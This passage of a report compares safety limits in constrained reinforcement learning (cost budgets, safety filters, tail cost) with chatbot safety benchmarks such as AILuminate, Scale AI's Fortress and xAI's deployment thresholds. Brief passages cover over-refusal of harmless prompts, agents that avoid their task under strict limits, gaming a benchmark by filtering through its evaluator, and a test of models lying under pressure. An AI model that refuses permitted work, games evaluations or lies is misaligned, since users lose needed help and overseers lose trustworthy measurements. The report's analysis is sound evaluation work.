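The clearest evidence for their view comes from Swimmer. With a budget of zero, CPO had no violations in 99% of episodes and C-TRPO had none in 97%. With a budget of 15, which allowed some violations, all four methods broke the speed limit in at least 99% of episodes.

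On the circling task, the larger budget raised safe reward from below 1 to 8.3 for CPO and 11 for C-TRPO. These results are an exception to Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that, on the easier tasks, the larger budget made the methods much less safe without substantially improving rewards. On Goal, the larger budget also brought C-TRPO close to SB-TRPO, which had 68% clean episodes and a safe reward of 1.6. The two differ by less than the variation between training runs. Part of SB-TRPO's advantage in the main comparison therefore came from giving the other methods a limit they handle badly.

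SB-TRPO also has a tuning setting, β. In a version that uses learned estimates of future reward and cost, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of clean episodes on Goal from 51% to 69% but reduced safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7, so someone still has to choose between reward and safety. The advantage over a budget is that β affects only training, so a robot that commits a violation still counts as having failed. Wagner and colleagues also used one value of β for all seven tasks, although they tried several values first.

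### Where a positive limit fits better

Milosevic and colleagues accept budgets for things that a robot uses up, such as its battery. Wagner and colleagues do too, and they also accept budgets for gradual wear. If the limit on consumption or wear were zero, the robot would not be allowed to move.

The claim that no positive rate of violations is acceptable goes too far, even for catastrophes. The US aviation limit on catastrophic failures is tiny but positive. Every car journey carries some risk of a crash, so a limit of exactly zero would rule out driving. Testers also need a positive limit to test against, because no number of clean tests can establish a rate of zero.

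One alternative is to require that an episode be free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1%, at least 99% of episodes must be free of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen cost budget can guarantee this, but that the two requirements are not equivalent. The designer still has to choose δ, but δ limits the chance of an accident, which is easier to compare with other risks than a count of simulated steps.

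Agents can also respond to a strict limit by avoiding the task. In Wagner and colleagues' videos, CPO and C-TRPO kept the car away from the area where its task was, and the Swimmer robot sometimes stayed in place or moved backwards. A stricter limit doesn't always make an agent safer. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both reward and safety with a budget of 2 than with a budget of 25.

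Zero violations are easier to reach when a separate program can overrule the agent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter placed between the agent and the robot. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by an emergency manoeuvre. If the robot could still stop safely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the emergency manoeuvre replaces it.

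Oh and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect filter, which intervenes only when it must, can still reach in the long run the return of the best policy that never commits a violation. On versions of Goal and Circle with the Car robot, their filter allowed no violations in five training runs, and the final return matched or exceeded that of CPO. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of danger instead of a simulation, allowed some violations.

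These results depend on favourable conditions. The obstacles in Goal were four fixed pillars and a wall, the filter could simulate the robot's future, and stopping was always safe. On a motorway, stopping can cause a crash. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) also reports a violation probability of exactly zero, in two small tasks where the agent could take an emergency action.

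### Limits on each action

A limit on each action falls between a budget for the whole episode and a ban on violations. It allows each action some cost, but later caution can't make up for an action that exceeds the limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) measures failure by adding up only the amounts by which actions exceed the limit. If the limit is 0.5 per action, two actions with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 meet it on average but have a total excess of 0.4.

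Some theorists use "hard" in a similar sense. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), a hard constraint means that a good episode can't cancel out a bad one. The limit for each episode may still be positive, so an agent can satisfy the constraint while committing violations in every episode.

A budget for the whole episode can also set the limit for each action. Wachi and colleagues show that, if costs can't be negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no action has a cost greater than the remaining budget. An agent that has used 20 of a budget of 25 may next take an action with a cost of up to 5. The budget then applies to every episode rather than to the average across episodes, but the agent may still use all of it in one action.

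Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget out. The basic limit for the next action is

(budget − cost so far) / (steps left).

With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the first action may incur a cost of at most 0.025. If each violation had a cost of 1, as in Safety Gym, this rule would forbid violations for most of the episode and then allow one at nearly every one of the last 25 steps. The rule therefore needs a cost that varies by degree. Tomashevskiy's simulated cars incur more cost the closer they get to other vehicles, and the limit is lower in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action would exceed the limit, a filter replaces it with a safer one.

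An action that stays within its limit leaves at least as much of the budget per step for the rest of the episode, so the basic limit falls only after an action exceeds it, for example because the cost estimate was wrong. Tomashevskiy instead describes this limit as tightening while the agent uses up its budget.

Across four driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same driving policy without a filter, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the budget rule. The guarantee also assumes that an action within the limit is always available, which may not be true when a car is already too close to the one in front.

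Other methods look ahead before they allow an action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds a pessimistic forecast of future cost to the cost so far, compares the sum with the budget, and keeps a known safe policy as a fallback. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, rule out an action if even the safest behaviour after it is expected to exceed the remaining budget.

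Brahmanage and Kumar also show why simply subtracting costs from the budget fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has 10 units left and takes a zero-cost action that leads, with equal chances, to an easy situation that will cost at least 4 more or a hard one that will cost at least 12. The expected minimum is 8, so the action appears to be within budget. But if the hard situation occurs, the agent cannot stay within its remaining 10 units.

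The proposed solution adjusts the remaining budget according to luck. The agent had 2 units to spare, so it gets 6 in the easy situation and 14 in the hard one, which still averages 10. Agents trained this way used an average of 57% of their budgets on one group of 21 simulated tasks and 67% on another group of 8. The original limit holds on average, but an unlucky episode can exceed it.

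## Policies that pass on average and fail in their worst episodes

A limit on mean cost does not cap how bad the worst episodes can be. Tail cost, technically called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of only those episodes. Investors use it to describe how much they could lose in bad times.

### The average of the worst tenth

Let *q*(*u*) be the cost that a share *u* of episodes do not exceed. The tail cost for the worst share α is

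CVaR α = (1/α) ∫ *q*(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 1 − α to 1.

With 100 test episodes, the estimate needs no calculus. The tester sorts the costs from the lowest, *C*₁, to the highest, *C*₁₀₀, and averages the last ten:

CVaR 0.1 ≈ (*C*₉₁ + *C*₉₂ + … + *C*₁₀₀) / 10.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with the cost budget of 25 that Safety Gym made standard. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but its mean cost over the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR 0.1) is 100, four times the budget. Averaging a chatbot's results across kinds of harm can likewise hide poor performance on one of them.

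The verdict also depends on the share of episodes that the tester averages. At CVaR 0.5, the average covers 50 episodes, of which 10 cost 100 and 40 cost nothing, so the same policy scores 20 and passes:

| Share averaged | Tail cost | Verdict with a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 100 | fail |
| Worst 10% | 100 | fail |
| Worst 20% | 50 | fail |
| Worst 40% | 25 | pass, with nothing to spare |
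| Worst 50% | 20 | pass |
| All episodes (the mean) | 10 | pass |

A tester who uses tail cost therefore sets two thresholds, the budget and the share.

A limit on tail cost also restricts how often episodes go over the budget. If CVaR 0.1 is at most 25, no more than nine of the 100 episodes can cost more than 25, because ten such episodes would average more than 25. But a policy that rarely goes over the budget can still have a high tail cost. One of Tetteh and Fleming's policies stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes but had a tail cost of 116, so the other six episodes must have cost at least 177 on average.

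### Mean cost 19, tail cost 139

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail cost of five standard methods that limit mean cost. Four of them appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, SAC-Lagrangian, adds the adjustable penalty to SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Each finished policy ran for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. These are the averages for PointGoal1, the Goal task with the Point robot and fewer obstacles:

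| Method | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost (CVaR 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Two of the methods also ran on PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, and two on the button-pressing task PointButton1. Across all nine combinations of method and task, tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

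A tester who looked only at mean cost would also have rejected eight of the nine. The ninth, CPO on PointGoal1, passes with a mean cost of 19, but its ten worst episodes account for almost three quarters of its violations, while the other 90 average about 6.

A later experiment on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, gave a more extreme result. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. They give the ratio as 10.2, which must be a rounding effect, because the total cost of the worst tenth of episodes can't exceed the total for all episodes. The true ratio is close to the maximum of 10, so nearly all the violations happened in the worst ten of the 100 episodes. OQ-SAC's return was about zero, so the robot was not doing the task in the other 90 either.

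*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports results for 175 policies, trained with seven methods on five tasks. Of these, 18 met the cost budget on average but exceeded it in their worst 5% of episodes. The cost was artificial, combining a small penalty for effort with an occasional spike when the robot's sensor readings were unusually large. Each policy was tested for only 20 episodes, so its worst 5% was a single episode. A policy with a 1-in-20 chance of a disastrous episode would have none in 20 episodes 36% of the time, so the true number may be higher than 18.

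### Where stricter training helped

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of making the constraint stricter on navigation tasks. The first lets the agent pursue reward only in situations that a learned predictor classifies as safe. The second shows the agent how much of its budget is left and replaces its reward with a penalty once it exceeds that budget. The third adjusts the Lagrangian penalty according to the worst of the last ten training episodes. The fourth predicts a range of future costs for each action and penalizes the worst part of that range.

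None of them worked in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. An agent can evidently stop making progress on its task and still commit many violations. In the navigation episodes with the highest cost, violations built up over long stretches, as they would if a robot got stuck in a hazard.

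The results were much better on four running tasks with a speed limit. OQ-SAC tries out actions that look good under optimistic estimates of reward and cost, but trains its final policy to avoid high predicted tail cost. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, giving return and then tail cost:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 3,255 / 597 | 2,868 / 0 |
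| Hopper (running) | 1,164 / 97 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Ant (running) | 2,909 / 6.1 | 2,656 / 0.9 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,273 / 6.8 | 1,617 / 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | −0.2 / 475 | 4.6 / 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | −2.6 / 245 | 1.2 / 397 |

OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run on three of the four running tasks. On Walker2d, one run in five exceeded it, with a tail cost of 28.3.

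OQ-SAC also met the tail limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper when it penalized mean cost instead of tail cost, and on Hopper this version earned a higher return (1,246). In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit of 25 when its training budget for mean cost was lowered to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. A mean cost of 2.5 would guarantee meeting the limit on any task, because CVaR 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, but an agent may be unable to reach 2.5 and still do the task.

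According to Tetteh and Fleming, the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with a typical return above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. This difference may arise because a runner can slow down a little, while a navigating robot may find hazards where it needs to go.

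A small experiment that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 gives this idea mixed support. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while its tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. But the policy trained with two hazards earned no return and had a higher tail cost than the one trained with four. The policy trained with one hazard also failed the tail test, although 90% of its episodes were safe and earned a high return. Each number of hazards had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

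Most of the study's other results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate rests on ten episodes. A policy with a 2% chance of an episode costing 150, and no cost otherwise, has a true CVaR 0.1 of 30, so it should fail. But 100 episodes have a 40% chance of including at most one costly episode, which would give an estimate of 15 or less. The results also don't separate the effect of task type from that of cost type, because at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task.

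### Rarer violations can be larger

Two other summaries, the violation rate and the excess cost, can lead to different conclusions. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reported both for agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience, without further training. In the Ant task, the robot had to discover a hidden speed limit within ten episodes, with a budget between 0 and 15.

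A violation here is an episode that goes over its budget. Excess cost is the average overspend across all episodes, with zero for those within the budget, and so

excess cost = violation rate × average overspend per violation.

The experiment compared an existing method, Safe AD, with A-Lag, which makes actions less likely if they have a high predicted cost. A-Lag raises this penalty after an episode over the budget and lowers it after one under the budget. The results for Ant include A-Lag with the penalty switched off:

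| Method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overspend per violation | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 |
| A-Lag, penalty off | 3.54 | 21.0% | 7 | 1.56 |
| A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 |

A-Lag went over the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time, so the two had nearly equal excess cost. A-Lag's penalty made its violations rarer but larger. Only the full A-Lag would pass a 20% limit on the violation rate, while only the version without the penalty would pass a limit of 2 on excess cost.

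The reverse happened on HalfCheetah, where A-Lag violated the budget more often than Safe AD (15.8% against 12.3%) but had a lower excess cost (1.99 against 2.46). A-Lag's mean cost was also slightly lower, so a reader who saw only the mean costs would not have known that it violated the budget more often.

Whether excess cost or the violation rate is the better measure depends on how harm grows with cost. Excess cost is a good guide if each extra second above a speed limit adds the same wear to a joint. The violation rate is better if the joint breaks as soon as the robot exceeds its budget, because the size of the excess then makes no difference. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes the second view and treats every episode over the budget as equally catastrophic, so a cost of 26 is as bad as a cost of 1,000.

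### Training an agent on its tail cost

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows how an agent can learn from tail cost directly. A neural network predicts a range of possible future costs for each action. The policy learns to choose actions that maximize predicted reward minus the penalty λ times the average of the worst share of those costs.

After a warm-up period, the method repeatedly adjusts λ by the usual Lagrangian rule, but using the tail cost of recent episodes instead of the mean cost. Keswani and colleagues use the costs the agent actually incurred because the network's predictions may be too low, especially early in training.

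For the policy with 90 episodes at 0 and 10 at 100, a rule based on the mean with a step size of 0.01 would lower the penalty by 0.15, since the mean of 10 is 15 below the budget. With the same step size, a rule based on CVaR 0.1 would raise it by 0.75. Keswani and colleagues prove that the tail rule never leaves the penalty lower than the mean rule would. But they trained with CVaR 0.5, which is 20 for this policy and would lower the penalty by 0.05.

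Their method had the lowest mean cost, or tied for it, on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They did not report tail cost, so we can't tell whether the worst episodes stayed within the budget. On four of the six running tasks, the method also had the highest return among methods whose mean cost was within the budget of 25. On all four navigation tasks, a rival within that budget earned more. On PointGoal1, for instance, the method earned 11.0 and the best such rival earned 16.4. This fits Tetteh and Fleming's contrast between the two kinds of task, although the method also differs from its rivals in how it learns to predict reward.

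In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1 violations per episode, no method met the limit even on average. Keswani and colleagues blame the unpredictable traffic.

### The price in caution and data

Caution can greatly reduce an agent's return. Chemingui and colleagues compared CPO with two methods that pay attention to the tail. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or EVO, fits a statistical model of extreme events to the highest costs. SteinGate compares recent costs with a reference pattern of acceptable ones. While the two are close, it trains for reward, and otherwise it only reduces cost. The table shows the last fifth of training on PointGoal1, with return averaged over the episodes within the budget of 25:

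| Method | Episodes within the budget | Return in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 |

These agents trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as Tetteh and Fleming's. With the two tail-sensitive methods, SteinGate and EVO, few episodes went over the budget on a task where every setting in the shorter study had failed the tail test. More training may therefore help. But SteinGate earned only about half of CPO's return, and EVO about a fifth.

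An agent that is too cautious may also fail to learn the task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally appears, and a longer path that avoids the guard. A risk-averse agent should take the long path. But when the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent sometimes took neither path, apparently because it had explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long one. OQ-SAC's optimistic exploration comes from this paper.

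How much reward a cautious policy gives up depends on how cost is defined. With the artificial cost in Hou and colleagues' experiment, a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the worst episodes earned almost as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on a navigation task (17.1 against 18.8), with about a fortieth of the tail cost. On Hopper, it earned 607 against 3,498. This reverses the pattern in Tetteh and Fleming's study, where running robots were the easy case. Hou and colleagues did not retune the standard methods for the new cost, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

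Tail training also needs more data, because an agent that learns only from its worst tenth of episodes ignores the other nine tenths. *Return Capping* (2025) reduces this waste by keeping every episode and capping its return. Training on a smaller share increases the need for data and weakens the guarantee that the agent has estimated its tail cost correctly. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a predicted tail cost is at most δ/√α, where α is the share of worst outcomes and δ measures the network's typical error across the whole range of costs. This bound is 1.4δ for the worst half of outcomes, 3.2δ for the worst tenth and 10δ for the worst hundredth. EVO reuses older data to steady its estimates.

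*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates the tail from the mean and standard deviation of all episode costs, rather than from rare events alone, using an inequality that holds for any shape of distribution. To guarantee that at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget of 25, it requires the mean plus three standard deviations to be at most 25. The policy with ten episodes at 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so it fails with 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. But the rule can also reject a policy that never exceeds the budget. If half of a policy's episodes cost 0 and the other half cost 24, it fails with 12 + 3 × 12 = 48.

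## Grades relative to a reference model in AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, grades a system mainly by comparing its violation rate with that of other chatbots, whereas the robots in the previous sections had to stay within a fixed budget. MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, released version 1.0 of the benchmark in December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

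The official test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and sexual content. MLCommons keeps these 12,000 prompts hidden and publishes another 12,000 for practice. The system gives one answer to each prompt, and the prompts are written as if by users who are not skilled attackers.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic evaluator, a group of language models that together label each answer as violating or not. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models these are or how it combines their labels. If it did, a developer could use the evaluator to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

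The share of answers labelled as violations determines the grade:

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | at least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 or more times the reference rate |

Version 1.0 differs in several ways from v0.5, a trial version from April 2024:

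| | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 7 | 12 |
| Evaluator | LlamaGuard, a public safety filter | secret group of models |
| Reference rate | worst of three models | worse of two models |
| Lowest grade starts at | 4 times the reference | 3 times the reference |
| Overall grade | lowest grade in any category | based on all answers together |

An update called v1.1 added French but kept the same scale, as MLCommons explains. There are also anonymous trial results in Chinese.

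### Why the scale is relative

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes alternatives to grading against a reference model. Fixed cutoffs, such as 25% for high risk and 0.1% for low risk, are easy to understand, but the designers had too little evidence to set them. They also thought that some hazards, such as child abuse material, would need stricter cutoffs. Another option was to rank the systems and call the top 10% low risk. This would penalise a safe system if others were even safer, and the result would depend on which systems took part.

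The designers preferred a reference model because it shows what current systems can achieve and allows different limits for different hazards. They kept one fixed cutoff, 0.1%, for the top grade.

In v1.0, the reference rate comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The worse of their two scores becomes the reference, both overall and in each hazard category, so at least two accessible models will always earn Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone.

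Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 0.8% of prompts. Its grade depends on the reference rate:

| Reference rate | Chatbot's rate divided by reference rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1% | 0.8 | Good |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | Fair |
| 0.25% | 3.2 | Poor |

The chatbot's grade falls from Very Good to Poor even though its behaviour does not change. It fails to meet the fixed 0.1% threshold in every row. To limit confusion, MLCommons ties each score to a version of the benchmark and requires companies to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

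The fixed and relative limits could also conflict. If the reference rate fell to 0.05%, a chatbot with a rate of 0.1% would be graded Excellent under the fixed limit, even though twice the reference rate would otherwise be graded Fair.

A buyer can't tell from a relative grade how many violations to expect. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of chatbots with and without attacks, gives the Good grade to violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A chatbot could be graded Good even if the evaluator labelled more than a fifth of its answers as violations. The overall reference rate in the 2024 trial was only 1.2%, but the prompts and the evaluator were different, so the increase doesn't show that chatbots became less safe.

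MLCommons describes its Good grade in one place as a "competitive" level of safety and in another as the "minimum acceptable" level, both given the state of the art. A comparison with other models can support the first description, but the second also requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

### The published grades

The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, and eight were graded Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were Fair and one was Poor. Mistral Large was Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its answers.

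Google's Gemma 2 9b, an accessible model, received a grade of Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. The reference must therefore have come from another accessible model with at least twice Gemma's violation rate. If the designers had used the better of the two models instead of the worse, every relative limit would have been at most half as high, and the model that actually set the reference would have received Fair at best instead of Good.

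Gemma 2 9b received a grade of only Good in MLCommons' French results. The grade alone doesn't show whether Gemma gave more violating responses in French or whether the reference rate was lower.

### Evaluator errors near the 0.1% line

The 0.1% threshold doesn't change when other models improve, but applying it requires a very accurate evaluator, because a chatbot can have at most 12 of its 12,000 answers labelled as violations and still be graded Excellent. In a single category of 1,000 prompts, the limit is one labelled violation, although 1,000 tests are too few to support a claim of a 0.1% violation rate.

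Let *p* be the chatbot's true violation rate, *a* the share of violations that the evaluator misses, and *b* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels as violations. The measured rate is then

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For a perfect chatbot, *p* is zero and the measured rate is *b*. If the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfect chatbot will have about 120 recorded violations, ten times the limit. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator has a high false-alarm rate because they designed it to miss as few violations as possible.

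Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, published error rates for five candidate evaluators for the jailbreak test. They started from 921 examples with known labels and applied their attack techniques to them. The last two columns below apply the formula to a perfect chatbot and to one whose true violation rate is 20%:

| Evaluator | Violations missed | False alarms | Measured rate, perfect chatbot | Measured rate, 20% chatbot |
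|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 27.1% |

With these error rates, even a perfect chatbot would fail to meet the 0.1% threshold under all five evaluators. It would come closest under Evaluator 2, but that evaluator misses most real violations. Goel and colleagues chose Evaluator 1 as the best balance, giving priority to catching violations. MLCommons warns that the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

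The chosen evaluator must raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, because three of the 39 chatbots it graded without attacks were Very Good. That grade required a measured rate of unsafe answers of at most 7.7%, which would be impossible if the evaluator mislabelled 29.7% of their harmless answers. But even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, a perfect chatbot's measured rate would be 30 times the limit for Excellent.

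No system was graded Excellent in this test or in the v1.0 results. Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold for that grade beyond what current systems achieve, to encourage progress, but evaluator errors may also keep systems from reaching it. People could check 120 flagged answers by hand and remove the false alarms. Finding the violations the evaluator missed would take much more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 11,880 answers.

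LlamaGuard missed many unsafe answers in the 2024 trial. Human reviewers checked 660 answers that it had flagged and 660 that it had not. They judged 302 of the flagged answers harmless and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. LlamaGuard had flagged only 4.8% of all answers, but if the error rates in the sample were typical, about 15% were unsafe. The estimate is rough because the sample was deliberately spread across systems and hazards.

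Ghosh and colleagues argue that evaluator errors affect relative grades less, because the same evaluator also scores the reference models. This is true of missed violations. If the evaluator misses 20% of violations for every system, the measured violation rates of the tested system and the reference model both fall by a fifth, and their ratio stays the same.

False alarms don't cancel in this way. Suppose that they affect 1% of harmless answers and that the evaluator misses no violations. A reference model with a true rate of 2% then has a measured rate of about 3%. The table shows what happens to two other chatbots:

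| True rate | True ratio to reference | Measured ratio | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.53 | Very Good to Good |
| 6% | 3 | 2.3 | Poor to Fair |

Here the false alarms push both systems towards the middle of the scale, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the uncertainty around a score can span several grades.

### One bad category among twelve

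A chatbot can get a high overall grade despite a serious weakness in one category. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, and the reference rate is 2% in every category. The chatbot gives violating answers to 9% of the prompts on suicide and self-harm and to 0.2% in each of the other 11 categories. That makes 90 + 22 = 112 violating answers out of 12,000, or 0.93%. This is 0.47 times the reference rate, so the overall grade is Very Good. On suicide and self-harm alone, the chatbot's rate is 4.5 times the reference rate, so its grade there is Poor.

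The v0.5 rule would have given this chatbot the lowest overall grade because it got that grade in one category. The designers used the lowest category grade as the overall grade to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. But readers can't tell from such a grade how the system did in the other categories, and with 12 categories, evaluator errors are more likely to produce at least one bad result.

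AILuminate addresses this by publishing a grade for each hazard alongside the overall one. A company that wants a chatbot for a counselling service can then see the Poor grade on suicide and self-harm and choose another system.

In the 2024 trial, five of the 13 systems received the lowest overall grade, High Risk. Only three of them received it in every category, so the separate grades show that the other two did better on at least one hazard.

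Violation rates for the 39 chatbots in Goel and colleagues' study also varied widely by type of content. Without attacks, the evaluator labelled 20% of their answers as violations on average, but the rate was 11% for hate and 41% for sexual content. On the scale for overall grades, a 20% violation rate would be graded Good and a 41% rate Fair.

Grades for individual hazards are relative too, so they can hide a weakness that most models share. If the reference models do badly on sexual content, a chatbot with many violations in that category may still be graded Good.

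The limits also differ between hazards in ways that don't match the harm. The 2024 trial published its reference rates, so we can apply the current scale to a chatbot that commits violations in 1% of its answers on every hazard:

| Hazard | Reference rate | Grade at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 0.3% | Poor |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | Fair |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.7% | Good |
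| Child sexual exploitation | 0.9% | Good |
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | Very Good |

The strictest limit is for weapons of mass destruction. The limit for child sexual exploitation is looser than the one for non-violent crimes, although the designers had named child abuse material as an extreme risk. These limits reflect what current systems can achieve, as do the task-specific budgets that Li and colleagues gave their robots.

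AILuminate can also count a violation under the wrong hazard, because it classifies each answer by the hazard of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the violation counts toward the defamation grade.

### Risk and refusals side by side

AILuminate's grades don't measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could pass without giving any useful answers, but considers such a system an outlier.

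*Fortress*, a leaderboard from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, reports both risk and refusals. Its 500 public test prompts ask for help with weapons, terrorism, and criminal or financial schemes. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it.

For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions about whether a response contains dangerous details. Three language models answer these questions for each response, and its risk score is the percentage of questions that at least two of them answer with yes. The leaderboard averages these scores over all harmful prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

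The ranking uses only the risk score, so a cautious model can come first despite refusing many harmless requests. A buyer can instead set a limit on over-refusal and choose the model with the lowest risk among those that meet it. With the scores from September 2025, the choice would be:

| Highest over-refusal allowed | Lowest-risk model | Average risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
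| 10% | OpenAI's o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| 5.5% | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| 5% | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| 1.5% | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 1.1% |

Lowering the over-refusal limit from 5.5% to 5% raises the risk score of the best qualifying model from 18.1 to 24.8. Four models have over-refusal scores between 5.0% and 5.3%, so whether they qualify depends on a few prompts out of 500.

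The average risk score has the same weakness as AILuminate's overall grade. One model might reveal 20% of the dangerous details in every answer, while another reveals all of them in one answer out of five and none in the rest. Both would score 20, although only the second gives anyone all the details. Averaging only the worst 10% of answers, as the tail cost does for robots, would give 20 for the first model and 100 for the second.

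## xAI's numerical limits for harmful answers and dishonesty

AILuminate's grades change when other chatbots improve. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, instead chose fixed limits. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a system:

- it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry;
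- its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

The first limit concerns malicious use, and the second concerns loss of control, where people could no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. xAI gives no reason for either number.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in March 2025 and found that xAI and the coding company Magic emphasised quantitative benchmarks much more than most others. At that time xAI had only a February draft (xAI, 2025), which applied to future models. xAI promised to update it within three months but took six.

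### Which queries are restricted

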